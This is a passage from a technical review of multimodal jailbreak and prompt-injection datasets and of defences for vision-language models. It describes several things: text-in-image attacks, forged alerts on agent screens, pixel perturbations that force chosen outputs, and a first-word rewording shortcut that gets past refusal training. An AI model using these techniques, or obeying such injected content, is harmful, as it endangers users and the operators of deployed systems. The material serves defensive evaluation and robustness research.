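| CS-DJ | Parts of a request among unrelated photographs | 11,015 | 78% | 75% | 78% |

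MML, FC Attack and CS-DJ, which all put text inside images, together supply 69% of the samples. A developer who trained on a random selection would therefore train mostly against this kind of attack. IDEATOR, the only multi-turn strategy, supplies 4%. No strategy produces visual prompt injection, because the user is the attacker in every sample.

Age alone doesn't make an attack useless. MML almost stopped working between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, while BAP became more than five times as successful. A developer who chose attacks by their success against Opus 4.6 would have kept MML and dropped BAP, a poor choice for Opus 4.7. Each rate comes from about 1,100 attacks, so chance can't explain changes of this size, but the cause may lie outside the model. Gallivanone and colleagues counted empty replies as failed attacks and think that most of these replies came from the provider's content filters.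 They also relied on an automated judge and did not inspect the replies by hand.

Datasets contain fewer distinct attacks than samples. Gallivanone and colleagues merged intents from four earlier benchmarks and added 747 about child safety, written with the help of GPT-5.4. They then removed near-duplicates whose similarity in meaning was above 90%. Judging by their totals, this removed 237 of 8,063 intents. A threshold of 80% would have flagged 661, but it often grouped intents with different meanings, so they kept the intents that only the lower threshold flagged.

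Repetition among the finished attacks is harder to measure. In the samples from BAP and IDEATOR, which make up only 31% of the collection, about 9% to 12% of the prompts were redundant, depending on the threshold. Gallivanone and colleagues excluded MML because its typed prompts follow a shared template and would have scored close to 100% similarity. FC Attack also uses a shared template. The images in those samples differ, but a model trained on all 21,550 could learn to refuse whenever the template appears, much as VLGuard-tuned models learned to refuse prompts with certain opening words.

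The collection could help a hospital train or test a general assistant that answers patients' questions, because its 55 subcategories include medical advice, misleading health information and the exposure of health data. It is much less useful for a model that reads scans. BAP and CS-DJ use everyday photographs from the public COCO dataset, IDEATOR uses generated pictures, and MML and FC Attack use rendered text and diagrams. No strategy starts from a medical scan with a known diagnosis, and no doctor judged the medical requests.

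The collection has even less for a carmaker, because none of its subcategories concerns driving. It might help test a dashboard assistant that talks to passengers. But a driving model has to read signs and choose an action, and a dataset of harmful requests can't teach it to keep driving safely when a sign is misleading.

### What one example contains

Two smaller datasets are closer to specialised use. O2M has 660 medical images and MMA-SafetyBench has 1,083 agent trajectories, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

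O2M, short for "optimised mismatched malicious", was originally the name of an attack. Huang and colleagues paired a harmful question with a scan that did not match the question's description, then used a search to strengthen the result. Xue and colleagues, who tested a medical defence on images from this work, use the name for the dataset. Their version has 11 subsets by scan type and organ, which would have 60 images each if they are equal in size. That fits the small version of 3MAD, which has 18 groups of 60.

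Each example in O2M pairs a scan with a typed question, and each scan comes with both harmful and harmless questions. The model should refuse the harmful ones and answer the rest. Testers compute any pixel or text attack separately for the model under test. The scan often has little to do with the harm; a request for help with insurance fraud, for example, is harmful whichever scan comes with it. Huang and colleagues found that giving four medical models a mismatched scan changed the success rate of harmful questions by at most two percentage points, which suggests that the models made little use of the match between scan and question.

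Adding images therefore doesn't add many new attacks. The full 3MAD has 66,609 images but only 1,080 prompts, or about 62 images per prompt. The plain harmful questions, with no strengthening, succeeded against those four models between 68% and 91% of the time. The models had hardly any refusal behaviour to overcome, so these figures reflect missing safety training more than the power of the attack.

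An example in MMA-SafetyBench is much larger. It begins with a harmless task, such as finding a product on a shopping site, and a record of the steps an agent would take. Wang and colleagues chose a step, replaced what the agent saw with a version containing a forged alert or instruction, and marked the response the attacker wanted. They used the same altered screen for every model. For web, desktop and mobile tasks, an attack succeeds if the model's predicted click lands inside the marked area. Nobody carries out the click, so the test does not show whether harm would follow.

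This scoring can miss a model that has been fooled but clicks in the wrong place. On desktop tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicked the attacker's target or gave an equivalent response 42.6% of the time. When Wang and colleagues also counted cases in which the model accepted the false instruction or abandoned its task, the figure was 79.0%. Some of the original prompts instructed agents to trust messages on the screen, which could have inflated the results. With more neutral prompts, average attack success across nine models and five kinds of task fell only from 55.2% to 50.6%.

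The trajectories also overlap. The 209 desktop examples come from 42 tasks, about five per task, and the 191 video examples come from 13 videos. All 1,083 are variations on three aims: provoking a destructive action, gaining unauthorised access or leaking data. The dataset is reasonable for comparing models on identical attacks. As training data, it would show a model many settings but relatively few kinds of deception.

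### Few attacks also make a weak test

A developer has to divide a small stock of attacks between training and testing. Suppose a hospital has 60 expert-checked attacks on chest X-rays, trains on half and tests on the other half, and none of the 30 test attacks succeeds. Its measured attack success rate is zero, but the true rate could be much higher. If the true rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

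$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For n = 30, the bound is about 9.5%, so the hospital cannot rule out that one attack in eleven would succeed. If one of its 30 attacks had succeeded, the bound would have been about 15%. With no successes in 300 attacks, the bound is about 1%. For larger tests with no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a developer who wants to show that the rate is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 independent attacks, all unsuccessful.

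Small datasets also make comparisons between defences less reliable. Zhu and colleagues tested four models on benchmarks of different sizes and found that attack success rates were unstable on the smaller ones, so they used 4,000 samples. Few specialised fields have nearly that many. Even O2M, with 660 images, has only about 60 for each type of scan if the subsets are equal. If none of 60 independent attacks succeeded, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate would still be 4.9%.

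The formula assumes that, once the overall rate is known, the result of one attack doesn't help predict the result of the next. Variants of the same attack break this assumption. If a model refuses a request because it recognises one phrase, it will probably refuse the same request in another font, on another scan or with a slightly different background. Ten such refusals therefore amount to closer to one independent result than to ten.

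A standard correction from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If a tester makes m variants of each original attack, and ρ is the correlation between the results of variants from the same original, the effective number of attacks is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

A test might use 300 attacks, made up of ten variants of each of 30 originals. If the variants' outcomes are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the test is as informative as 300 independent attacks. If all ten variants of an original always succeed or fail together, ρ is 1 and the test is only as informative as 30 independent attacks, so the bound returns to 9.5%. At ρ = 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 55 independent attacks, and the bound is roughly 5%.

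The same reasoning applies to MMA-SafetyBench. If a model resisted all 209 desktop attacks, the bound would be 1.4% if the attacks were independent, but 6.9% if attacks on the same task always had the same result. For the 191 video attacks, the figures are 1.6% and 21%. The 21% is probably too pessimistic, because the questions differ and the forged alert may matter more than the surrounding footage. But if many videos carry nearly the same alert, counting videos instead of attacks would not remove the overlap either. A tester can reduce this problem by grouping attacks by their original wording or method, keeping each group entirely in training or entirely in testing, and reporting the number of groups as well as attacks.

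Scoring errors also limit what a larger test can show. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 score the trajectories and compared its scores with those of three security researchers on a random sample of 300. GPT-5 and the researchers disagreed on 10 (3.3%), mostly about whether a model had refused or partly complied. A tester who used the same judge and found no partial compliance in 300 attacks could calculate an upper bound of 1% on the rate of partial compliance, but the judge's error rate could be higher than that.

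The bound also applies only to the kind of attack tested. It does not cover adaptive attacks, because an attacker who finds a rare attack that works can use it repeatedly.

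## Experiments that train on perturbed images

A program can compute pixel perturbations from any image, so the shortage for this attack family is of images, especially labelled ones. Most researchers therefore train on everyday photographs and test whether the protection carries over to other images, while a few train on a handful of images per class. Nearly all of them work on CLIP because a more resistant CLIP image encoder can replace the original in any larger model built on it.

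### Two ways to harden the encoder

CLIP's image encoder φ turns an image into a vector, and its text encoder ψ does the same for a caption. To classify a chest X-ray, a program writes one caption per class, such as "an X-ray with fluid" and "an X-ray without fluid", and picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, on a scale from −1 to 1. Researchers call the method zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

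The gaps between captions' similarities to an image are small. Suppose an image's similarities to two captions are 0.28 and 0.24. CLIP divides each by a temperature τ of about 1/100 before converting them to probabilities, so the first caption gets 98%. An attack that moves each similarity by only 0.03 in the wrong direction cuts this to 12%.

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced the first defence of this kind, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), in 2023. It trains the image encoder and leaves the text encoder frozen:

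$$\min_\phi \sum_i \; \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_{y_i}))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))/\tau}}$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ is its correct class, $t_k$ is the caption for class k, and z is an altered copy of $x_i$ in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε. In the X-ray example, the attack raises the loss from 0.02 to 2.1, and the outer step changes φ to lower it again. TeCoA needs a list of class names and a correct class for every training image.

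Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, pointed out two weaknesses. TeCoA takes account only of the captions in its training set, which for ImageNet means 1,000 classes, so it can distort the picture's relation to every other caption. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector, whereas LLaVA's projector uses the whole vector. Lengths can therefore drift during training without affecting the loss, and LLaVA then receives features unlike those it learned to read. Their own method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), drops the captions:

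$$\min_\phi \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \big\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x_i) - \phi(x_i+\delta)\big\|_2^2$$

$\phi_{\text{org}}$ is a frozen copy of the original encoder, and δ is the change to the picture. Training searches for the altered picture whose features lie furthest from the clean picture's original features, then moves them closer to those original features. The budget also allows δ = 0, so the same loss keeps the clean picture's features close to their original values.

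FARE needs no labels or captions, so a hospital could run it on an archive of unlabelled X-rays. But it can only preserve what the original encoder already did. If CLIP cannot distinguish fluid from healthy lung, an encoder trained with FARE will not distinguish them under attack either.

Schlarmann and colleagues also proved that keeping the features close to the originals keeps the similarity to any caption close, including captions absent from training. For every text t,

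$$|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x),\psi(t))| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2}$$

This bound is loose in practice. If the vector moves by a tenth of its length, a similarity could change by up to 0.2. In *AGFT*, Cui, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that the original CLIP's best-matching caption had an average similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.22 for captions in general. The bound therefore guarantees that the best caption stays ahead of even an average one only if the vector moves by no more than about 2% of its length. This makes the experiments better evidence for FARE than the theorem.

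Both methods need little computation by the standards of the field. Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

### The hardened encoder inside LLaVA

Schlarmann and colleagues then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and changed nothing else. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by accuracy under an attack computed on the defended model itself with a budget of 4/255. The last column is a score out of 100 for correctly answering whether an object appears in a picture.

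| Encoder and its training budget | Questions about photographs | Questions about text in photographs | Is the object there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.5, then 0.0 | 37.1, then 0.0 | 84.5 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 66.9, then 21.8 | 24.1, then 8.8 | 75.9 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.7, then 23.0 | 31.9, then 9.1 | 80.8 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 63.2, then 31.7 | 20.7, then 9.3 | 72.2 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 68.3, then 30.5 | 27.6, then 10.9 | 76.3 |

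The two methods protect LLaVA about equally well, but FARE reduces accuracy on unaltered images less. With an encoder hardened by either method, LLaVA makes more mistakes about whether an object is in an image, which would concern a hospital that uses a model to check for fractures.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output an exact sentence chosen by the attacker, such as false medical news or an invitation to visit a website. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original encoder at both 2/255 and 4/255, and none succeeded against encoders trained at 4/255. Their conclusion that such attacks are "no longer possible" is a little strong, because zero successes in 150 independent attempts leaves a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the success rate, and an attempt counted as a success only if the whole sentence appeared word for word. Causing any wrong answer is much easier,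 since attacks still reduced accuracy on questions about photographs from 68.3% to 30.5%.

Each of these attempts ran for 10,000 steps, and the attack was much less successful with 500. Its success also depended on the attacker's knowledge of the defence. On a captioning test, LLaVA with the 4/255 FARE encoder scored 102 on clean photographs, 105 on pictures attacked using the original encoder, and 41 on pictures attacked using the FARE encoder. Testing only with attack images made for the original encoder would have shown no damage.

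Schlarmann and colleagues also optimised images to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. Without any attack, LLaVA complied with 12 requests using the original encoder and 13 using FARE, so hardening the encoder did not make it refuse more often. At a budget of 32/255, eight times FARE's training budget, it complied with 28 using the original encoder and 16 using FARE. At 64/255, the figures were 36 and 23. FARE seems to protect usefully well beyond its training budget, but the researchers call the test preliminary and warn that a better attack might do more damage.

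### Softer targets and richer captions

Later methods mostly combine the two ideas. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) groups methods by what they preserve from the original model. FARE matches the original encoder's features. PMG-AFT trains on an adversarial classification task like TeCoA's and also matches the original model's predictions. AdvFLYP matches both features and predictions, and trains on captioned web images. Sim-CLIP (2024) is similar to FARE but compares features by cosine similarity instead of squared distance.

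Cui and colleagues used the original CLIP's predictions as training targets in place of TeCoA's correct labels. If CLIP gives 98% to one caption and 2% to another, the encoder learns to reproduce roughly that split on the attacked image, which preserves some of CLIP's information about how the classes relate. Copying a flatter version of the split worked better than copying it exactly, so they used a higher temperature for the target, which turns the 98% into about 95%. The loss uses class names but not each image's correct class, so in principle it also suits unlabelled images.

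They trained on ImageNet with a perturbation size of 1/255 and tested on 15 datasets, including ImageNet. Under a 20-step attack, average robust accuracy was 46.6%, against 38.5% for TeCoA and 43.5% for GLADIATOR, the best earlier method in the comparison. The lead over GLADIATOR fell from 3.1 points to 0.9 under AutoAttack, a standard set of stronger attacks. Accuracy on unaltered images was 61.4%, down from 66.2% for the original CLIP.

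*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests the attacks used for training for a weakness. TeCoA and its successors compute each attack against one caption, "a photo of a" followed by the class name. When Zhang and colleagues attacked pictures of six kinds of animal this way, every picture became less similar to its caption. But when they compared the same pictures with fuller descriptions of each animal's appearance, written by a language model, similarity fell for only 64.8% of them. With a method that also compares separate patches of the picture, it fell for 28.6%. Some attacked pictures matched the descriptions better than before.

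Zhang and colleagues computed each attack against five descriptions of the class at once, because an attack that depends on one phrase is a poor training example. They trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 small pictures in 200 classes, with a perturbation size of 1/255. Their method builds on TGA-ZSR, which guides training by the parts of the picture that match the caption. Average robust accuracy on 15 other datasets was 35.4%, compared with 31.5% for TGA-ZSR.

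It is less clear that the richer text caused the gain. As the number of descriptions increased from one to ten, the average over four datasets changed erratically, from 50.3% with one description to 43.9% with three, 53.2% with five and 45.1% with ten. TGA-ZSR, which doesn't use descriptions, averages 47.1% on the same datasets, better than half of the ten settings. The best setting was also chosen using the test datasets.

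Zhang and colleagues also tried 12 new templates, such as "a sketch of a". TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy was 46.8% with the template used in training and between 43.6% and 46.8% with the new ones, which suggests that training on one template had not left it with a serious weakness to other wordings. Their own method led TGA-ZSR by 6.4 points on the training template and by 4.8 to 7.0 points on the others. The new templates are only rewordings, so the test doesn't show what happens with full descriptions.

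The lead also shrank to 1.2 points under AutoAttack. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the full ImageNet, two versions of their method reached 30.8% and 31.7% accuracy on attacked images, compared with 31.3% for TeCoA and 32.8% for PMG-AFT, although both versions were at least 8 points more accurate on unaltered images. With a larger encoder, they report a ten-point lead over FARE, but their figures for attacked and unaltered images are identical on three datasets, probably because of a copying error that would inflate the average.

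Comparisons between papers are even less reliable. TeCoA at 1/255 averages 26.0% in one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, 31.3% in another and 38.5% in Cui and colleagues' work, with the same size of encoder and similar test datasets. The first version was trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the second on ImageNet for one pass and the third on ImageNet for ten. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that a set-up tuned for Tiny-ImageNet gives worse results on ImageNet, and that TeCoA itself improves when its search takes ten steps instead of the original two. The choice of baseline settings can also change a result. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024), which introduced TGA-ZSR, reports 23.8 points more robust accuracy than FARE, but the lead was 13.6 points in Zhang and colleagues' comparison.

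### Training on a few images per class

All of these encoders were trained on at least 100,000 images. Few-shot methods use between one and 16 labelled images per class and update far fewer parameters, which makes it harder for the model to memorise such a small set.

Adversarial prompt tuning leaves both encoders frozen and trains the caption. In place of the words "a photo of a", the program puts a short series of vectors $v_1, \dots, v_m$ in front of each class name and adjusts them:

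$$\min_{v} \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(\phi(x_i+\delta),\, \psi([v_1,\dots,v_m,\text{class names}]),\, y_i\big)$$

The loss ℓ is the same classification loss as TeCoA's. Training 16 vectors of 512 numbers each would change only 8,192 numbers. The developer can share one series of vectors among all classes or learn a separate series for each. Either way, a better caption can widen the gap between the right class and the others, but it cannot stop an attack from moving the picture's features. Few-shot adversarial prompt learning (FAP) also adds trainable vectors on the image side and uses a loss that balances the features of clean and attacked pictures.

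Cui and colleagues note that another prompt method, AdvPT, assumes that the attacker cannot see the learned prompt. Such a defence may fail if the prompt leaks. Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, also report that some prompt methods are less accurate on unaltered images than CLIP without further training.

Ghiasvand and colleagues used LoRA instead, adding very small (rank 2) matrices to both encoders. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, LoRA then trains 3,072 parameters rather than 589,824. The algorithm uses a single perturbation for a whole batch of images, improves it over several search steps, updates the LoRA matrices, and carries the perturbation into the next round.

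The table shows accuracy on unaltered images followed by accuracy under a 20-step attack. The adversarial versions used ten search steps in each round.

| Dataset | Ordinary LoRA, 16 images per class | Adversarial, 1 image | Adversarial, 4 images | Adversarial, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.4, then 5.5 | 42.9, then 22.4 | 65.9, then 45.1 | 67.0, then 57.6 |
| Caltech101 (common objects) | 96.3, then 31.1 | 77.5, then 40.8 | 95.0, then 89.4 | 96.1, then 92.0 |
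| DTD (textures) | 72.4, then 9.3 | 42.1, then 6.1 | 59.6, then 44.5 | 68.3, then 58.7 |
| Food101 (dishes) | 84.3, then 2.5 | 64.5, then 34.5 | 82.6, then 65.4 | 82.8, then 62.2 |

Training on one image per class gave little protection on textures and lowered accuracy on unaltered images in every dataset. Training on four images per class recovered most of the accuracy on unaltered images and added a lot of protection. This fits the theoretical result that robustness takes more examples than accuracy does. But the number of training steps also rose with the number of images, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from more data rather than longer training.

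More search steps helped when data were scarce. With 16 images of each texture, increasing the steps per round from one to ten raised robust accuracy from 15.8% to 58.7% and lowered ordinary accuracy by about 2 points. This may be the most useful result for a small field, because a hospital can buy computing time more easily than labels.

The attack in this test was fairly mild, however. Ghiasvand and colleagues used a budget of 10 for training and 2 for the 20-step attack. They don't state the scale, but it is presumably 0 to 255. If so, the model trained against changes five times larger than those in the test. They also tested at a budget of 10, but with a single-step attack, which can be misleading. With one image per texture, accuracy was 33.4% under the single-step attack and only 6.1% under the 20-step attack, even though the 20-step attack had a fifth of the budget.

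"Few-shot" refers to the number of images per class, so the total depends on how many classes there are. One image per class on ImageNet is 1,000 labelled images, and 16 per class is 16,000. A hospital that wants to detect fluid has two classes, so 16 images of each would give it only 32. Ghiasvand and colleagues also used a separate labelled set to choose the best version of each model, which a hospital would need too. None of their eight datasets contains medical or satellite images.

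### From new images to new kinds of attack

The next table arranges the results for the larger training sets by how much the test differs from the training. Each figure is robust accuracy averaged over many datasets. A dash marks a test that the paper's main experiments did not include.

| What is new in the test | FARE, trained at 2/255 | Cui and colleagues, trained at 1/255 | Zhang and colleagues, trained at 1/255 |
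|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset only | 43.1% | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Dataset, and twice the budget | 20.5% | 29.8% | — |
| Dataset, and four times the budget | — | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Dataset, and another way of measuring the budget | — | — | — |
| Dataset, and AutoAttack at the training budget | 43.1% (two of its attacks) | 42.8% | 30.1% |
| Text inside the image | — | — | — |

**New datasets.** These averages combine very different results for everyday and specialised images. STL-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. EuroSAT contains satellite images of ten kinds of land use, and PatchCamelyon contains microscope images of lymph-node tissue with or without tumour. Here are accuracy on unaltered images and robust accuracy, with the same budget in training and testing.

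| Encoder | Budget | STL-10 | EuroSAT | PatchCamelyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 96.1, then 88.7 | 26.1, then 12.8 | 49.9, then 40.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 98.5, then 90.1 | 25.4, then 6.2 | 50.0, then 41.9 |
| FARE | 4/255 | 96.0, then 74.4 | 18.3, then 11.1 | 50.0, then 50.2 |
| Cui and colleagues | 1/255 | 95.7, then 88.5 | 25.1, then 16.3 | 55.5, then 33.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1/255 | 93.3, then 79.0 | 25.8, then 12.4 | 49.9, then 47.1 |

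Protection carries over very well to photographs of ordinary objects, but the trained encoders classify satellite images poorly even without an attack. In Schlarmann and colleagues' test, the original CLIP classified 62.6% of unaltered satellite images correctly. FARE training at 4/255 reduced this to 18.3%, while guessing would score about 10%. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, PMG-AFT reduced accuracy on unaltered satellite images from 45.4% to 25.9%.

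Robust accuracy alone is misleading on the tissue images. FARE's 50.2% at 4/255 is the highest in its column, but a model that always answers "tumour" would score about 50% with or without an attack, and the encoder is probably doing something close to that. Even the original CLIP scored only 52.0% on these images, so FARE had almost no performance above chance to preserve. A hospital should look first at accuracy on unaltered images, and ignore the robust figure if that accuracy is near chance.

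None of these experiments trained on the specialised images. FARE could have done so without labels, and few-shot LoRA with only a few labels, so the poor results reflect the choice of training images as well as the methods. An encoder trained on tissue images might do much better if it started from a model that could already classify them.

Doubling the perturbation budget reduced robust accuracy by about a third to a half in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues and by Cui and colleagues. Quadrupling it reduced robust accuracy by at least three quarters. Robust accuracy was again lowest on specialised images. In Zhang and colleagues' test at 4/255, it was 43.4% on STL-10, 0.01% on tissue images and zero on satellite images.

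Training at the larger budget helps some methods but not all. Cui and colleagues' method reached 25.0% at 4/255 after training at 4/255, compared with 8.9% after training at 1/255, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 61.4% to 49.5%. PMG-AFT scored 6.7% at 4/255 after training at 4/255, compared with 7.2% after training at 1/255.

All these budgets cap the change to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). An attacker could instead face a limit on the total change, such as the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images (the ℓ2 norm). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by 4/255 produces a distance of about 6, and an attacker could use the same distance to turn about 12 pixels from black to white. Training only on faint changes does not expose an encoder to such spots.

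The main experiments on these encoders give no figure for this case. Two other results give reason for doubt. Kang and colleagues found that ordinary image classifiers lost some protection against other distortions when the training budget grew, and Tramèr and Boneh proved that two kinds of protection can conflict. A developer with a hardened encoder could run the test in an afternoon, since standard attack software covers both norms.

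Cui and colleagues trained with a two-step search and then tested 15 attack settings at the same budget of 1/255, which they describe as diverse unseen attacks. Average robust accuracy was 52.3%, higher than the 46.6% under the ordinary 20-step search, because most of the new attacks were weaker. Six of them had to push the picture towards one particular wrong class, which is harder than producing any error. The lowest figure, 42.8% under AutoAttack, is more informative than the average. So within one family of attacks and one budget, changing the algorithm lowers these encoders' robust accuracy by only a few points, much less than a larger budget does. Schlarmann and colleagues' figures already reflect a change of algorithm, because they trained with a simpler search than the AutoAttack methods they tested with.

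**Text inside images.** A black letter on a white background changes some pixel values by the full 255 steps, far outside a budget of 4/255. A more specific reason to expect no protection is that the FARE loss trains the new encoder to respond to each clean picture as the original did, and a picture with a sentence printed on it counts as clean. If the original encoder passed that sentence on to the language model, the new one is trained to do the same.

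The training makes LLaVA somewhat worse at reading text. With the 4/255 FARE encoder, its accuracy on questions about text in photographs fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. An attacker could probably overcome that with larger letters, so although the encoder stopped LLaVA from repeating a website invitation hidden in faint noise, it may still let LLaVA read one in plain print. A defence against printed text has to change what the language model does with the words, because a hospital would not want an encoder that cannot read the L or R on a film.

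## Experiments that train on refusals of harmful requests

Developers train the language model separately to refuse harmful requests, because a more resistant image encoder does not make a model refuse them. This training requires example requests with suitable replies, and what the model learns depends on the wording of the examples as well as their meaning. VLGuard and SPA-VL, two widely used public datasets, provide such examples in different forms.

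### What the two datasets contain

A VLGuard item consists of an image, an instruction and the reply the model should give. Zong and colleagues took 2,000 training images from existing collections of personal photographs, memes, dangerous objects and misleading advertisements. They used GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as input, to classify each image as harmful or harmless and to generate the instructions and replies.

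Each harmful picture has one instruction and a refusal that explains the problem. For example, one picture contains dubious advice for curing ringing in the ears, and the instruction is to follow it. Each harmless picture has two instructions, one that the model should answer and one that it should refuse. For a photograph of a woman watching a musician, the first asks what her expression suggests, and the second asks for personal details about the people shown. The 977 harmful and 1,023 harmless pictures give 3,023 pairs of instructions and replies, and about two thirds of the target replies are refusals.

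Zong and colleagues used these pairs in two ways. Post-hoc fine-tuning, which produced the results given earlier, starts from a finished model and took less than an hour on two GPUs for the smaller LLaVA. In mixed fine-tuning, they added VLGuard to LLaVA's original instruction data and repeated the whole instruction-tuning stage. VLGuard made up 0.3% of the combined data. A hospital that has downloaded a finished model would probably choose post-hoc fine-tuning, because mixed fine-tuning requires the original data and much more computation.

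On a set of harmful typed requests, the original LLaVA complied 26.5% of the time, the post-hoc version 6.0% and the mixed version 4.0%. Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA, had complied 9.5% of the time before it was trained on images, so both versions more than reversed the loss of safety from that training. They also resisted pixel perturbations somewhat better than the original, although VLGuard contains no perturbed images. An attack computed on the tuned models still made their replies more toxic, but less so than the original model's.

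Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) built *SPA-VL*, a preference dataset in which each item has an image, a question, a chosen reply and a rejected one. They produced 100,788 items automatically and set aside 93,258 for training. They took pictures from a large web collection and had Google's Gemini write three prompts for each, bypassing its safety training to get the more harmful ones. Twelve models supplied replies. GPT-4V then compared two replies at a time for harmlessness and helpfulness, judging each pair once in each order.

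The chosen reply is only the better of the two. An automatic classifier flagged 11.7% of chosen replies as unsafe, compared with 42.2% of rejected ones. Training on SPA-VL is therefore a relative of safety fine-tuning, with a different loss. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the two methods that Zhang and colleagues used, the loss for each item is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right)$$

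Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to the image and question, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. The chosen and rejected replies are $y_c$ and $y_r$, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The other method, PPO, trains a separate model to score replies and then trains the main model to produce replies with high scores.

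### How many examples refusal training needs

Zhang and colleagues trained LLaVA on random amounts of SPA-VL. The table gives the DPO results as percentages. MM-SafetyBench contains harmful questions, some typed and some accompanied by pictures or text in images. The next column uses typed harmful requests with an added instruction to begin by agreeing. HarmEval is SPA-VL's own test set of 265 questions.

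| Preference items | MM-SafetyBench, attack success | Typed requests with added instruction, attack success | HarmEval, unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 99.8 | 44.2 |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99.6 | 43.4 |
| 1,000 | 18.8 | 96.7 | 26.0 |
| 5,000 | 4.5 | 40.0 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| 30,000 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 90,000 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

Training on 100 items had almost no effect, and training on 1,000 made a clear difference only on HarmEval. Most of the improvement came between 1,000 and 10,000 items. The slight rise in the last row means little, since the percentages work out to 10 successful attacks out of 672 on MM-SafetyBench, compared with 4 in the row above.

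VLGuard needed far fewer safety examples than SPA-VL. Zong and colleagues varied the number from 100 to 2,000 and kept the ordinary data fixed. A small number was enough to make LLaVA refuse plain harmful requests, but resistance to the added instruction kept improving with more. The datasets' different training targets probably explain part of the gap. VLGuard pairs every unsafe instruction with an explicit refusal, whereas a model trained on SPA-VL has to learn from differences between two replies that may both be safe or both be poor.

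Training on more varied replies also made the attack less successful. With about 10,000 SPA-VL items, the attack with the added instruction succeeded 65.4% of the time when the replies came from the three safest models, 60.8% when they came from the five least safe, and 6.5% when they came from all twelve. This may be useful to a small field, because collecting replies from more models costs a hospital much less than having radiologists write new requests.

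### Opening words as a shortcut

A model might learn to refuse from a few hundred examples because refusing is a simple behaviour, or because the training questions contain an easy clue about which ones to refuse. VLGuard has such a clue in the opening words of its questions, which Chen and colleagues counted. More than 80% of the questions the model should answer begin with "what", while only questions it should refuse begin with "share".

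If 10% of the questions to refuse also began with "what", VLGuard would have roughly 820 harmless questions and 200 unsafe ones with that opening. A model that saw only the first word could predict an answer rather than a refusal for all of them and be right 80% of the time. Training reinforces whatever makes the target reply more probable. If the first word already makes that reply much more probable, training does less to teach the model what makes a request harmful.

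VLGuard's pairing of questions on harmless pictures may even strengthen the shortcut, because it forces the model to rely on the words.

Chen and colleagues checked the explanation by blanking out single words. Blanking out "what" in an unsafe question made the tuned model much more likely to refuse, and blanking out "share" in a harmless one made it less likely to refuse. They show this for only a few questions, but it is more direct evidence than the word counts. Blurring the pictures, adding noise or altering their colours changed the success rate of reworded questions by less than one percentage point, which also suggests that the weakness comes from the text.

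Their rewording test used the questions for VLGuard's 442 harmful test pictures, each reworded to begin with "what". They counted an attack as successful if the model did not refuse and a second model judged its reply relevant. With three tries, the attack counted as successful if any one of them succeeded. NPO and RMU, in the last two rows, are unlearning methods.

| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original question | Reworded, one try | Reworded, three tries |
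|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 64.25% | 74.43% | 90.27% |
| VLGuard, mixed | 0.23% | 24.66% | 54.98% |
| VLGuard, post-hoc | 0.23% | 25.34% | 46.83% |
| VLGuard, NPO unlearning | 2.49% | 6.99% | 12.92% |
| VLGuard, RMU unlearning | 1.29% | 5.06% | 10.18% |

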